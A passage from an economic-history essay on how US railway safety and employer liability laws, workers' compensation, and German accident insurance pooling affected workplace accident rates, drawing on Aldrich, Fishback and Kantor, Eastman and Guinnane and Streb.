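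Several provisions dealt with trains that mixed cars from different companies. A railway that had equipped enough of its own cars with brakes could refuse other companies' cars that lacked compatible ones. Before the act, a railway that refused cars might have lost the traffic or faced a legal dispute. The American Railway Association could propose a standard height for drawbars, the bars that carry the couplers, and if the association did not, the Commission had to set one. The Commission adopted the industry's proposal in June 1893. Congress did not name Janney's coupler or any other design, so a railway could still buy an automatic coupler that did not work with its neighbour's.

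A railway that broke the law owed a $100 penalty for each violation, such as moving an unequipped car, whether or not anyone was hurt. The penalty was half of Aldrich's estimate of the cost of a worker's death. Government lawyers had to learn of a violation and sue to collect, so the expected cost of each violation was less than $100.

The act also let the Commission extend the deadlines. Railways asked for more time, and the Commission gave them until 1 August 1900 to comply fully. In 1903 Congress closed gaps in the law by extending the equipment rules to all vehicles on railways engaged in interstate commerce and replacing the vague requirement for "sufficient" braked cars with a minimum of 50 percent of the cars in a train. The Commission raised the minimum to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

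### What section 8 changed

Section 8 of the 1893 act also changed the liability rules. An employee hurt by a locomotive, car or train that a railway was using in violation of the act had not "assumed the risk thereby occasioned", even if he knew about the violation and stayed in the job. Before the act, the more obvious a danger was, the more easily a railway could argue that the worker had accepted it, and the danger of a link-and-pin coupler would have been obvious to a brakeman.

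*Denver & R. G. R. Co. v. Arrighi*, published by vLex, shows the difference the act made. On the evening of 19 November 1901, Arrighi went between two narrow-gauge freight cars with link-and-pin couplers. One of the cars was carrying interstate traffic. The drawheads crushed his left hand, and he lost three fingers. He based his claim entirely on the railway's failure to fit automatic couplers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (1904) explained that before the act took full effect, he would have assumed the ordinary risks of coupling such cars, and the company would not have been liable. The company instead had to argue that Arrighi's own negligence had contributed to the injury, a defence that section 8 had left in place along with the fellow-servant rule.

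Courts also had to decide which equipment was unlawful. A worker named Johnson lost his hand at Promontory, Utah, while coupling a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the locomotive's Janney coupler and the dining car's Miller hook could not lock together on impact. Past Paper Hero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co., 196 U.S. 1 (1904)* describes how he had to go between them to finish the coupling.

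In 1902 the Eighth Circuit decided for the railway. According to Past Paper Hero's summary, the judges thought that the coupler requirement did not cover locomotives, that a dining car waiting on a siding was not moving interstate traffic, and that mismatched couplers were no violation. They concluded that Johnson had therefore assumed the risk. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1904. In its opinion, published by FindLaw, the Court treated locomotives as cars for this purpose and gave weight to the aim of sparing men from going between the ends of cars. A railway could no longer satisfy the act with two automatic couplers that did not work together, which was important because railways had to exchange cars.

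In 1908 the Supreme Court went further. It ruled in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Taylor* that taking reasonable care to maintain equipment covered by the Safety Appliance Act did not protect a railway from liability. If a drawbar was at the wrong height, the company was responsible however carefully it had inspected the car. Railways were therefore strictly liable for defects in the required equipment, though a worker still had to show that the defect had contributed to his injury.

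### The liability acts of 1906 and 1908

Ranney reports that some Midwestern states abolished the fellow-servant rule for railway employees in the 1860s and 1870s. Congress limited both that rule and the contributory negligence defence for railways nationwide in the first Employers' Liability Act of 1906. The Supreme Court struck down the act in January 1908 because it also covered employees whose work was unrelated to interstate commerce. That April, Congress passed a narrower act for railway workers engaged in interstate commerce.

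The U.S. Code's *Liability for Injuries to Employees* (1958) contains the 1908 act and its later amendments. The act made a railway liable for an injury caused wholly or partly by the negligence of any of its employees, which ended the fellow-servant rule for these workers. Under this act, Farwell could have sued over the switchman's mistake.

Contributory negligence no longer defeated a claim, but the jury reduced the damages in proportion to the worker's share of the fault. If a worker lost $1,000 and was 60 percent to blame, he could recover $400. Under a Wisconsin law of 1907, he would have recovered nothing, because it allowed recovery only when the railway's negligence was greater than the worker's. If a railway's breach of a safety statute had contributed to the accident, the jury could not reduce the damages for the worker's carelessness.

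The 1908 act removed the defence of assumption of risk only when a breach of a safety statute had contributed to the injury. In *Southern Railway Co. v. Crockett* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the defence otherwise remained as it had been at common law. According to the opinion on Justia, the railway argued that the worker had admittedly known of the defects in the equipment and so had accepted the danger. It could use this argument only if the defects did not break the safety law. A man who knowingly worked with a dangerous tool that no statute covered could still lose his claim, even if the railway had been negligent in giving it to him. In 1939 Congress removed the defence whenever the negligence of the railway or its employees had contributed to the injury.

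| Law | Fellow-servant rule | Contributory negligence | Assumption of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Appliance Act, 1893 | No change | No change | Ends for injuries from unlawful equipment |
| Liability act, 1908 | Ends | Reduces damages; no reduction if a breach of a safety statute contributed | Ends if a breach of a safety statute contributed |
| Amendment, 1939 | No change | No change | Also ends if the railway's negligence contributed |

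In a 1916 opinion (available on FindLaw), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes applied the equipment rules and the liability rules together in the case of a man who had lost an arm. After a locomotive backed up to a car and failed to couple, the man saw that one drawhead was out of line and reached in to straighten it. Under the old law, the railway could have argued that he was careless and that he knew the danger. The two acts barred both arguments if unlawful equipment contributed to the injury. In accidents without such a violation, the worker still had to prove negligence.

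### The accident record

Aldrich gives the coupling death rate among American trainmen as 1.73 per thousand in 1889, 1.20 in 1895 and 0.78 in 1901. The rates for British trainmen in those years were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.74. The American figure of 1.73 probably belongs to 1893, because it matches McDonald's count for that year of 310 deaths among 179,636 trainmen. McDonald's yearly counts, taken from the *Railway Age Gazette*, give the following rates.

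| Year | Trainmen | Coupling deaths per thousand | Coupling injuries per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

More than half of the fall in deaths between 1893 and 1901 came in the first year. The country was in a depression, railways employed 11 percent fewer trainmen than the year before, and the deadline for couplers was still years away. A comparison that starts in 1893 therefore probably overstates the act's effect. Between 1895 and 1901 the death rate fell by 35 percent in the United States and 11 percent in Britain, where railways kept coupling by hand. Even after the change, American trainmen were slightly more likely than British ones to die while coupling.

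Injuries are better evidence of the equipment's effect than deaths, since there were many more of them and chance therefore affected the yearly rate less. The injury rate changed little between 1897 and 1899, then fell by 60 percent in the two years around the final deadline of August 1900. It stayed low afterwards, even when deaths rose again in 1904. Changes in reporting may have affected both series. The *Railway Age Gazette* suspected that more complete reporting in later years hid some of the improvement.

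Deaths from falls and overhead obstructions, the main dangers of hand braking, fell from 3.25 to 2.03 per thousand trainmen over the period of Aldrich's figures. Together, coupling and braking deaths fell by about 2.2 per thousand. The death rate from all causes fell by only about 1.3, from one trainman in 115 in 1893 to 7.35 per thousand in 1901, so deaths from other causes must have risen. If railways had become more careful, or if slack traffic had made all the work safer, those other deaths should have fallen too. The new equipment is the most likely explanation for the difference.

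### Productivity, the mandate and liability

Railways were buying the equipment before Congress required it, which Aldrich attributes to productivity as well as safety. They had also widely adopted a brake on passenger trains without a federal mandate. Some of the improvement would therefore have come without the 1893 act.

The act probably brought adoption sooner. If productivity alone had been enough to make every railway finish by 1898, none would have needed an extension. The sharp fall in injuries around the final deadline also suggests that many unequipped cars remained in use until the late 1890s. The mandate also addressed the problem of mixed trains, because each railway could expect the others to buy the equipment too. *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes* reports that the share of cars and locomotives with train brakes rose from under 12 percent in 1889 to over 98 percent in 1910.

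The change in liability is harder to credit with this first wave of buying. Section 8 applied only to unlawful equipment, so before the deadlines it gave a brakeman no new claim over a link-and-pin coupler. A railway might have bought early to avoid future claims, but the $100 penalty was due to start at the same time and also gave it a reason to buy early. Section 8 could still have encouraged railways to keep the equipment in working order, particularly after the *Taylor* decision. It also gave a railway a reason to reject another company's unlawful car, since the railway using the car would have to pay if it hurt someone. That put some pressure on the car's owner, which the old rule had hardly done.

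The liability acts are a better test because they raised the cost of accidents without requiring a new device. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before the 1908 act and $2,000 after it. The 198 coupling deaths of 1908 would have cost the industry about $40,000 at the old rate and about $396,000 at the new one. Railways now had more reason to pay for inspections, training and repairs as well as equipment.

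Fishback and Kantor report that a 1992 study by Buffum found that the 1906 federal liability act reduced railway accident rates. That act lasted less than two years, so any lasting effect must have come largely from its replacement. Fishback and Kantor think the law worked on railways because companies could prevent many accidents by improving machinery, which was cheaper than watching every worker.

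Buffum's result supports the care model against the claim that wages cancel the effect of a liability rule. But in the same years Congress also limited railwaymen's working hours, in 1907, and required more safety equipment, including ladders and hand brakes, in 1910. Kim and Fishback (1993), in *Institutional Change, Compensating Differentials, and Accident Risk in American Railroading, 1892–1945*, note that unions also expanded while federal law was raising railway liability in stages. Aldrich finds that the death rate of railway employees fell steadily after 1910, and counts higher accident costs among the causes. Liability plausibly contributed, but how much is uncertain.

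### Waivers and the British debate

Removing a defence does little if an employer can make workers give up their claims as a condition of employment. The 1908 act voided any contract, rule or device intended to do this. A railway could still deduct from the damages whatever it had contributed to insurance or relief benefits paid to the injured worker. This kept it from paying twice without letting it use a small relief payment to avoid a large claim.

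British law had allowed such contracts. The Employers' Liability Act 1880 had relaxed the fellow-servant rule for some accidents, including those caused by railwaymen in charge of signals, points or trains. It also capped damages at three years' earnings. In 1882, in *Griffiths v Earl of Dudley*, an English court held that a worker could sign away his rights under the act, and that the agreement bound his widow. Employers then set up accident funds and required workers to join them and give up their legal claims, a practice known as contracting out.

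A fund could be a fair exchange, since it gave injured men some money without a lawsuit. Critics thought employers were using the funds to make workers pay for their own accidents. The men's contributions covered part of the cost, and benefits were low. If workers paid half of each benefit, for example, preventing an accident would save the employer only half the benefit.

In 1893 the Liberal government proposed to abolish the fellow-servant rule, remove the cap on damages and forbid contracting out. The House of Lords insisted on allowing employers to contract out, and the government dropped the bill in 1894. Joseph Chamberlain, then allied with the Conservatives, favoured limited compensation for accidents regardless of fault. Parliament adopted this approach in the Workmen's Compensation Act 1897 for railways, mines, factories and some other dangerous work. Workers could still sue under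 the 1880 act instead.

Historians have often praised Chamberlain's plan and called the Liberals unimaginative. His plan was clearly better for compensating victims, because it also covered accidents that were nobody's fault. But many supporters of the Liberal bill, including trade unionists, wanted above all to prevent accidents. They thought employers would take more care if negligence could cost them an unlimited sum.

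The factory guard example shows when they would have been right. The guard costs $40 a year and reduces expected harm from $100 to $25. Under a law that makes the owner pay half of every loss, the guard lowers the owner's payments from $50 to $12.50, a saving of $37.50, which is slightly less than its cost. Under a negligence rule with full damages and no defences, an owner with the guard pays nothing, while an owner without it pays every victim who wins. The guard is then worth buying if more than two in five victims win.

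British workers had reason to doubt that they would do so often. According to an account written shortly before the 1897 act took effect, legal expenses could consume a small award, and men were reluctant to give evidence against their employer. Under the 1880 act, a worker also got nothing if the employer died before the case was decided. A 1908 act gave American railway workers something close to the Liberal proposal, and they still sue for damages under it instead of claiming workers' compensation.

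## Compensation without fault: factories and coal mines

Most other American workers came under workers' compensation, which forty-three states adopted between 1911 and 1921. The laws probably helped reduce deaths from machinery in factories, but two studies linked them to more deaths in coal mines.

### What employers had to pay

New Jersey's 1911 law, which many other states copied, had much the same terms as Virginia's later one but paid bereaved families 45 percent of the dead man's wage instead of half. Fishback and Kantor calculate that, for a man on the national average wage, its payments were worth a lump sum of about two and a half years' earnings. In Vermont the payments were worth less than two years' earnings, while in Oregon they could be worth more than eight, because a widow who did not remarry kept her pension for life.

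An injured worker received up to two-thirds of his wage while he could not work, after a waiting period of three days to two weeks. Employers had fought for the two-thirds limit so that workers would still lose money by getting hurt. Weekly maximums often reduced the share further. When Georgia's law took effect in 1921, its $10 weekly maximum for a bereaved family was less than a third of the average manufacturing wage of about $31.

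Most states exempted firms with fewer than five workers, and many excluded farm workers, domestic servants, casual labourers and public employees. Some legislatures also exempted particular trades, such as logging in Maine and cotton ginning in Texas. Workers who were drunk at the time of the accident or had caused it maliciously received no compensation.

Families who qualified usually received compensation. In 1915 the investigator Mary Conyngton found that 2.9 percent of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4 percent in Connecticut had received nothing, compared with about 45 percent in the surveys of the old system. Average payments in both states were within 2 percent of what the law prescribed. Both states had agencies to enforce payment, and workers may have done less well in states that left disputes to the courts.

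Employers could no longer use the three defences or wait until a widow needed money badly enough to settle. They owed a scheduled amount for almost any serious injury at work, so the main way to pay less was to have fewer accidents.

### Deaths in Pittsburgh before the laws

Pennsylvania had no compensation law until 1916. For *Work-Accidents and the Law*, Eastman (1910) investigated every work death that the coroner recorded in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, from July 1906 to June 1907. She and her colleagues read the inquest records, visited families, talked to fellow workers and toured mills and mines. Of the 526 deaths, 195 were in steelmaking, 125 on the railways, 71 in mining and 135 in other work.

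Cranes killed almost twice as many men in the steel mills as explosions did, though people in Pittsburgh associated mill deaths with molten metal.

| Cause of death in steelmaking | Deaths | Precautions that Eastman discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Cranes | 42 | Removable plugs, chain inspection, warnings |
| Mill railways | 31 | Automatic couplers, tunnels under tracks, lookouts |
| Falls | 24 | Railings |
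| Explosions of hot metal | 22 | Left to steel experts |
| Rolling machinery | 10 | Gear covers, removable keys |
| Electric shock | 8 | Keeping wires away from walkways |
| Falling piles of steel | 8 | Stronger supports |
| Furnace gas | 5 | Loading furnaces mechanically from below |
| Other | 45 | Various |

Many of these precautions were simple. Seven men died because a crane moved while they were on it or on its runway, often 50 or 60 feet above the floor. A removable plug in the crane's electrical circuit could prevent such deaths. The repair man took it out and put it in his pocket, and nobody could start the crane until he put it back. Some mills relied on warning signs in the crane cabs instead. In one mill, a company safety inspector found only a single dingy card, hanging unused.

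The plug was cheap, but stopping a crane was expensive. A superintendent told Eastman that if a crane stopped delivering ingots, the mill that rolled them would soon be idle, and the rail mill would then run short of steel. So men made repairs while the crane was running. In the care model, the cost of this precaution includes the steel production lost while the crane is stopped.

The mills' small "dinkey" trains still had pin couplings years after Congress had required automatic couplers on interstate railways. Boys and young men, mostly aged sixteen to twenty, coupled the cars, which often carried hot steel. An automatic coupler cost $10 to $30 a car, and some companies had begun to fit them.

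At a pipe works, a seventeen-year-old whom Eastman calls Angelo Guira pulled a lever to clear each red-hot pipe from a trough. One night a pipe arrived before he had cleared the previous one and drove it through his body. The company then put up an iron plate to stop any pipe that shot out of the trough.

Such deaths often cost an employer very little. Of the families of 235 married men in the survey, 59 received nothing and another 65 received $100 or less. Pennsylvania's courts also refused claims from foreign dependants who lived abroad. Four Slavic labourers, none of whom had relatives in the United States, died under falling crane loads after a hook or chain broke. The employer paid only $7 for one man's week in hospital and about $75 for each funeral, which was less than the cost of putting $20 couplers on four cars.

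Superintendents told Eastman that workers' own carelessness caused 95 percent of accidents. When she sorted 377 fatal accidents by apparent fault, she attributed 30 percent solely to employers or their managers, 28 percent solely to the victims or their fellow workers, 16 percent to both sides and 26 percent to neither. She may have understated the employers' share, because much of her evidence was inquest testimony from the company's foremen and workers, who had reason to blame the dead man.

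Eastman also thought employers could prevent many of the accidents that workers caused, because employers controlled the hours, the pace and the training. One fifteen-year-old died while asleep in a wheelbarrow, eight hours into a thirteen-hour night shift. She argued that employers would put output first until they faced a "uniform and unescapable penalty" for each injury and death that did not depend on clever lawyers or sympathetic juries. The compensation laws came close to what she proposed.

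### Guards, interlocks and safer machines

Compensation raised the cost of a worker's death from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand, and many employers' insurance premiums rose as much as fivefold. These figures come from The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a history of factory safety based mainly on Aldrich's book *Safety First*. In response, large firms set up safety departments and hired engineers to run them. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned.

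The engineers first put guards around the gears, belts and blades that caught hands and clothing. Workers sometimes removed a guard because it slowed them down, so engineers added interlocks, which kept a machine from starting unless its guard was in place. They fitted reversing mechanisms so that a worker could clear a jam without reaching into the machine. They also redesigned power levers so that bumping one by accident would turn the machine off, not on. Elsewhere in the plant they put railings on walkways and built bridges over the tracks.

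Safety departments also changed how people worked. One steel company found that men in their first thirty days had accidents at twelve times the company average, which gave it a strong reason to train new workers. Firms taught men where to stand, how to stack materials and how to attach a lifting hook. They also put workers on the committees that investigated accidents.

Engineers at the Ford Motor Company made their machine tools safer and then gave the drawings to the toolmakers. As other large firms began to prefer machines with built-in guards, manufacturers made the guards standard, and eventually a buyer could not get a machine without them. This probably protected workers in small factories too. A small firm had little reason to pay extra for a guard, because its insurance premium hardly depended on its own accidents. Once guards were standard, it got one whenever it bought a new lathe.

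Workers had rarely demanded these changes. In the building and coal trades, only eleven of more than 50,000 recorded strikes in the 1880s and 1890s were directly about safety. Miners struck at least five times against a new safety lamp. The Roots of Progress concludes that workers thought little about rare disasters but noticed the daily inconvenience of guards and goggles. Strikes are an incomplete measure of what workers wanted, since a man who thought a job too dangerous could leave instead. Still, the record suggests that few employers would have faced pressure from workers to fit a particular guard, which weakens the argument that wage bargaining would have produced the same equipment.

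### How much of the improvement came from the laws

Aldrich reports that between 1910–13 and 1937–39, the steel industry's injury rate fell from 44.1 to 11.7 per million hours worked, and its death rate fell from 0.40 to 0.13. He believes that compensation laws and stricter employers' liability started the long decline in work accidents.

In steel, however, the decline seems to have started before most of the laws. The industry's injury rate was 80.8 in 1907, according to another figure from Aldrich's research reproduced in The Roots of Progress. If the figures are comparable, the rate had fallen 45 percent by 1910–13, when the first states were just beginning to adopt compensation. The early data are patchy, and 1907 may have been an unusually bad year because the mills were running at full capacity. Even so, steel companies were clearly working on safety before the law made them pay more.

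In April 1908 the United States Steel Corporation set up an accident prevention committee, which sent inspectors from one subsidiary to examine another's plants. The Carnegie Steel Company's inspector told Eastman that he had made 2,000 recommendations in seven months. Large companies could afford such programmes and had the most to lose from bad publicity. They may also have expected new laws, since Minnesota, Wisconsin and New York soon appointed commissions to study the question. Compensation cannot have first drawn these companies' attention to safety, but it gave them a reason to continue and other firms a reason to follow.

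Changes unrelated to safety policy also made factories safer. In older factories, a central engine drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts, and belts caught and killed eleven men in the year Eastman studied. Electric motors on individual machines made most of the shafts and belts unnecessary, and electric light made hazards easier to see. Labour turnover also fell, so factories had fewer new workers, who were the most likely to get hurt.

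After allowing for lower turnover and shorter hours, Aldrich estimated that safety technology and practices reduced injury rates by 3.7 percent a year from 1926 to 1945, or by about half in total. Only part of this safety work was a response to compensation laws.

### Comparing states

States adopted compensation laws in different years, which allows a more direct test. Electrification affected the whole country, so if the laws themselves reduced deaths, each state's death rate should have fallen relative to the others after its law took effect.

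Chelius (1976), whose study Fishback and Kantor describe, made this comparison for 26 states from 1900 to 1940. He used death certificates to count deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 percent of which happened in workplaces. He divided each state's deaths by its labour force, compared the result with the national rate and allowed for state safety regulations. Machinery deaths fell after states weakened employers' legal defences, and also after states adopted compensation laws.

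The size of the labour force is a poor measure of how long people spent near dangerous machines. A state whose farm workers moved into factories could have had more machinery deaths per worker even if every machine had become safer. Comparing each state with the national average does not solve this, because states mechanised at different speeds. Fishback and Kantor warn that such errors could hide the true pattern.

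Buffum (1992) reanalysed the same deaths with more data on each state, including its spending on safety inspection and the shares of workers in unions and in large firms. When he otherwise followed Chelius's method, he found the same reduction. In other versions of the model, the effect of compensation was smaller, and he could not rule out that it was zero. When he used the states' own published counts of industrial deaths, compensation appeared to increase deaths. Fishback and Kantor give this result little weight because reporting rules differed between states and may have changed when the new laws arrived.

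The evidence for factories thus points towards fewer deaths, but not firmly. It is more convincing alongside the history of the safety departments, which shows what firms did to prevent accidents.

### More deaths in the coal mines

Fishback had better data for his study of coal mining. Federal agencies had recorded deaths, the number of miners and the time they worked, so he could measure the risk per hour underground. He compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and days the mines were open. Employers' liability laws were associated with a 20 percent higher death rate, and compensation laws with a 28 percent higher rate. The 20 percent increase meant one more death a year for about every 965 full-time miners. Buffum used a slightly different sample and found increases of 25 percent for employers' liability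 laws and 19 percent for compensation laws.

Fishback and Kantor's proposed explanation begins with the layout of the mines. In the American "room and pillar" method, miners worked in separate rooms off the main passages and left pillars of coal between them. Timber props held up the rest of the roof. Coal and timber were cheap, so the method produced a lot of coal per man, but it scattered the workforce. British mines concentrated the work in fewer places, which Aldrich says made supervision easier. That may be one reason British liability laws had no measurable effect on mining deaths.

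Roof falls caused 48 of the 71 mining deaths in Eastman's survey. The miner usually had to set a prop every seven feet, which could take fifteen or twenty minutes. He earned nothing for that time because the company paid him by the ton. A mine superintendent told Eastman that when a man had almost filled his last car of the day and reached a spot that needed another prop, he would tap the roof with his pick, decide that it sounded solid and carry on loading.

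Under the old law, a miner who was hurt taking this risk could expect little or no money, because the company would say that he had been careless. Under the compensation system he was paid anyway, so an injury cost him less. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else bears more of the loss.

Compensation law could change a miner's decision about whether to set all his props. If a hypothetical miner skips some of them, he can load enough extra coal to earn $40 more a year, but his chance of an injury that would cost him $1,000 rises by five percentage points. The added expected loss is $50, so he sets the props if he has to bear all of it. If compensation covers half, he bears only $25 and comes out $15 ahead by skipping them.

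The employer now pays the other $25 a year in compensation for each miner who does this. Suppose the employer could stop these miners by hiring one supervisor for every ten miners, at $1,000 a year each. That would cost $100 a year per miner, so the employer pays the compensation and lets the roof falls happen.

The same supervision cost much less in a factory. Fishback and Kantor estimate that a foreman who needed a whole day to visit sixty men underground could have seen sixty factory workers in about two hours. He could also watch the whole floor from a catwalk. Factory owners could also install machine guards, which protected workers even when the foreman was away.

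Benefits paid only to miners who survived could still lead to more deaths. A miner who skipped a roof prop did not know whether a roof fall would bruise him, break his leg or kill him, and only one mining accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal. If men took more chances because an injury would cost them less, some of the additional accidents would be fatal.

Fishback and Kantor argue that the laws did not make miners worse off, because the men chose to trade some safety for higher earnings. In the example, each miner gains $15. But wages in coal mining fell by about the cost of the insurance. If pay drops by $25 to cover the extra claims, every miner ends up $10 worse off than if all had set their props, leaving aside the value of being insured. No miner can avoid this by setting his own props, since that would hardly affect the general level of pay.

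### Doubts about the coal result

The increase might partly reflect better reporting. Before compensation, an injured worker who expected no money had little reason to report an accident and risk a reputation as a troublemaker. Fishback and Kantor (2000) show in *A Prelude to the Welfare State* that reports of serious non-fatal accidents in Ohio rose from 795 in 1910 to 7,344 in 1912, after the state had tightened its reporting rules and introduced compensation. Because such figures are almost useless for judging whether injuries became more common, the studies of this period use deaths.

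Employers could not hide deaths as easily as injuries. At the Stonega coal company, reported injuries per ton of coal doubled after Virginia's law took effect, while reported deaths per ton stayed about the same. But reported deaths in Ohio rose 20 percent, from 163 to 195. That increase is small compared with the jump in injuries, but it is as large as some of the effects found in coal. Fishback and Kantor accept that they cannot completely dismiss better reporting as an explanation.

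Eastman's inquests raise another difficulty. The evidence showed the miner to be at fault in only 14 of the 48 deaths from roof falls, and suggested that nobody could have prevented 22 of them. If her county was typical and careless propping alone caused the increase, a 28 percent rise in all mining deaths would mean about 20 more on top of the original 14, more than doubling deaths of this kind. That is a large response to a benefit that still left the miner with much of the loss. However, the inquests may have missed some cases of haste, and miners could also have taken more risks around trains and explosives.

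Aldrich (2001), reviewing Fishback and Kantor's book in *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, was "not entirely convinced". He pointed out that supervision must have been expensive in metal mines too, yet deaths there declined. Railway trainmen were also notoriously hard to watch, and their death rate fell sharply from about 1907. The railways began surprise checks on whether men followed the rules, and they invested in signals, which made the lines safer and more efficient.

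Aldrich offered two other explanations. The first was that coal companies had too little financial reason to prevent accidents, because some mining states kept compensation costs artificially low and many small mines paid premiums that did not fully reflect their own accidents. The second was that mining itself became more dangerous. People in the industry blamed the First World War for bad practices that led to many more roof falls in the 1920s, and new machinery brought further risks. Fishback had accounted for coal-cutting machines, but not for every kind of mechanisation.

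An earlier version of Fishback's study, from 1987, gives some support to the first explanation. Death rates were 23 percent higher under compensation laws that gave a state fund a monopoly on insurance, and 20 percent higher where private insurers competed with a state fund. Where there was no state fund, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. If miners were only responding to the promise of benefits, the type of insurer should not have mattered, unless states with funds also paid higher benefits. Perhaps some state funds did a poor job of charging dangerous mines more.

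Neither of Aldrich's explanations accounts well for the increase under employers' liability laws, which came before compensation in many states, because those laws did not create state insurance funds and many predated the war. They weakened the employer's defences, so a careless miner had a better chance of being paid, as the moral hazard explanation requires. That explanation remains plausible, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

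Mine owners also had more control over the roof than the explanation implies. Heavy blasting loosened the rock above the miners. Eastman cites a federal report that credited limits on explosives with making European mines safer. In France, deaths from falls of roof and coal dropped from 1.26 per thousand miners a year in 1871–75 to 0.47 in 1896–1900. An American company could have limited the size of each charge without posting a supervisor in every room, though it might have had to accept less coal per man.

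### Later evidence on moral hazard

The two-thirds limit and the weekly maximums initially left workers to bear much of the loss from an injury, which gave them some reason to be careful. Many states raised their maximums in the 1970s, and because compensation is exempt from income tax, benefits came close to replacing a worker's full take-home pay.

Most of the modern studies that Fishback and Kantor review find that higher benefits lead to more reported non-fatal injuries. In contrast, Moore and Viscusi (1990) found that workers' compensation reduced fatal accidents.

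Both results can be right. A death costs an employer far more than a sprained back, so the employer has more reason to prevent it. No worker wants to risk dying for a benefit, but some may take a little less care to avoid a minor injury, stay at home longer or report an injury that did not happen. Higher benefits also encourage people to report genuine injuries they would otherwise have ignored. The researchers tried to allow for this but could not be sure they had succeeded, so some of the increase in injuries may only be an increase in reporting.

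Moore and Viscusi's result is consistent with the one from coal. Where minor and fatal accidents result from different mistakes, employers can reduce deaths even while claims for minor injuries rise. In a mine, a missing prop could cause either kind of accident, so carelessness about minor injuries also meant more deaths.

If the moral hazard explanation is right, liability improves safety most when the party that pays can control the hazard cheaply. A factory owner could prevent many injuries by guarding a machine once, but a mine owner depended on hundreds of men to make the right decision every few feet. Technology can change which hazards an employer can control. Firms once had to persuade workers to keep guards on their machines, until interlocks prevented a machine from starting with its guard off.

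## Insurance premiums and the incentive to prevent accidents

When an employer is insured, the insurer compensates injured workers. If a guard prevents an injury, the insurer saves that compensation, and the employer gains only if its premium falls. In the factory guard example, under a law that makes the owner pay two-thirds of every loss, an uninsured owner saves $50 a year in compensation by buying a $40 guard. An owner who pays a flat premium saves no compensation by buying the guard.

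### Germany's accident associations

Germany made accident insurance compulsory for factories, mines and steelworks in 1884, as part of Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's system of social insurance. An 1871 law had made railways strictly liable for injuries, but workers in other industries still had to prove fault, and few could afford to try. Under the 1884 law they no longer had to prove fault, but they lost the right to sue. A permanently disabled worker received two-thirds of his former pay. If a worker died, his widow received 20 percent of his pay and each child 15 percent, up to 60 percent in all. The scheme covered almost three million workers in 1885 and 9.2 million in 1914.

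Employers paid for the scheme through associations of firms in related industries, which insured their own members. By 1914 there were 68 associations. Makers of musical instruments had a single national association, while iron and steel firms had eight regional ones. *Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) uses the files of the Imperial Insurance Office, which supervised the associations, to study how they charged their members.

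Each association sorted its members' plants into classes and gave every class a risk figure. In 1886 the smelting and rolling mill association of Rhineland-Westphalia had six classes, with figures from 25 for lime works to 100 for iron bridge installations. For a firm i with all its plants in one class, the yearly contribution was

Cᵢ = E × WᵢGᵢ / (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + WₙGₙ),

where E is the association's total spending that year, W is a firm's wage bill and G is the risk figure of its class. Suppose a firm accounts for a tenth of the sum in the brackets. If the association spends 50,000 marks, the firm pays 5,000. If one of its workers then has an accident that costs 2,000 marks, the firm's own bill rises by 200 marks and the other members pay the remaining 1,800.

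The risk figures came from the accident records of a whole class of firms. Between 1885 and 1893, for example, the wool-spinning mills in the textile association had 72 deaths, 12 permanent total disabilities, 652 permanent partial disabilities and 109 temporary ones. The association counted these as 10, 30, 15 and 1 points each, for a total of 10,969 points among 209,257 full-time workers, or about 52 points per thousand workers. A death counted for less than a permanent partial disability because a widow's pension cost less. A mill without a single accident got the same figure as the rest. In 1893 one association was still explaining to its members that they all had to pay, because "the possibility of an accident exists in all firms".

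### How pooling weakens the incentive

Guinnane and Streb use a simple model to compare this arrangement with one in which each firm bears its own losses. In the model, a firm can reduce its expected accident costs per worker by an amount e if it spends v(e). Each further reduction costs more than the last.

A firm spends v(e) on precautions that reduce its losses by e. If it bears its own losses, it adds precautions until v′(e) = 1, where the last mark spent saves one mark. If n equal firms share their losses equally, each keeps only 1/n of what its precautions save. Each stops when v′(e) = 1/n, so it rejects any precaution that saves less than n marks for each mark spent. If a firm pays a fixed rate regardless of its accidents, it gains nothing from precautions and so spends nothing on them.

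Suppose, for illustration, that v(e) = e²/100.

| How the firm pays | Reduction in expected losses per worker | Spending on precautions per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Bears its own losses | 50 marks | 25 marks |
| Shares losses with nine equal firms | 5 marks | 0.25 marks |
| Pays a fixed rate | None | None |

In a pool of ten equal firms, an owner who buys the $40 factory guard receives only $5 of the $50 it saves, so no owner buys one. All ten would be better off if they all did, since each would spend $40 and save $50. But $45 of that saving would come from the other nine guards, and an owner would receive it whether or not he bought his own.

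The model exaggerates what Germany lost in 1884, because it treats every firm as strictly liable under the 1871 law. Outside the railways, many injured workers had received little or nothing. However, private liability insurers had taken more account of each firm's accident history than the associations later did.

Two other features of the German formula weakened the incentive. An association kept each set of risk figures for three to five years, so even a class whose members all became safer had to wait for lower contributions. The Imperial Insurance Office also made associations base new figures on every accident since their founding. In iron and steel, serious non-fatal accidents fell from 5.8 per thousand workers before 1909 to 4.7 in 1910, but the old accidents stayed in the calculation. The office argued that more data gave better estimates, but several associations pointed out that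 this is true only if the danger has not changed. In 1896 the engineering and small iron association proposed figures based on just three years of data, because its new safety rules had made the older records a poor guide.

A firm could lower its contribution immediately by cutting its wage bill, so the formula gave it more reason to replace workers with machines than to make its existing machines safer.

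### More risk classes

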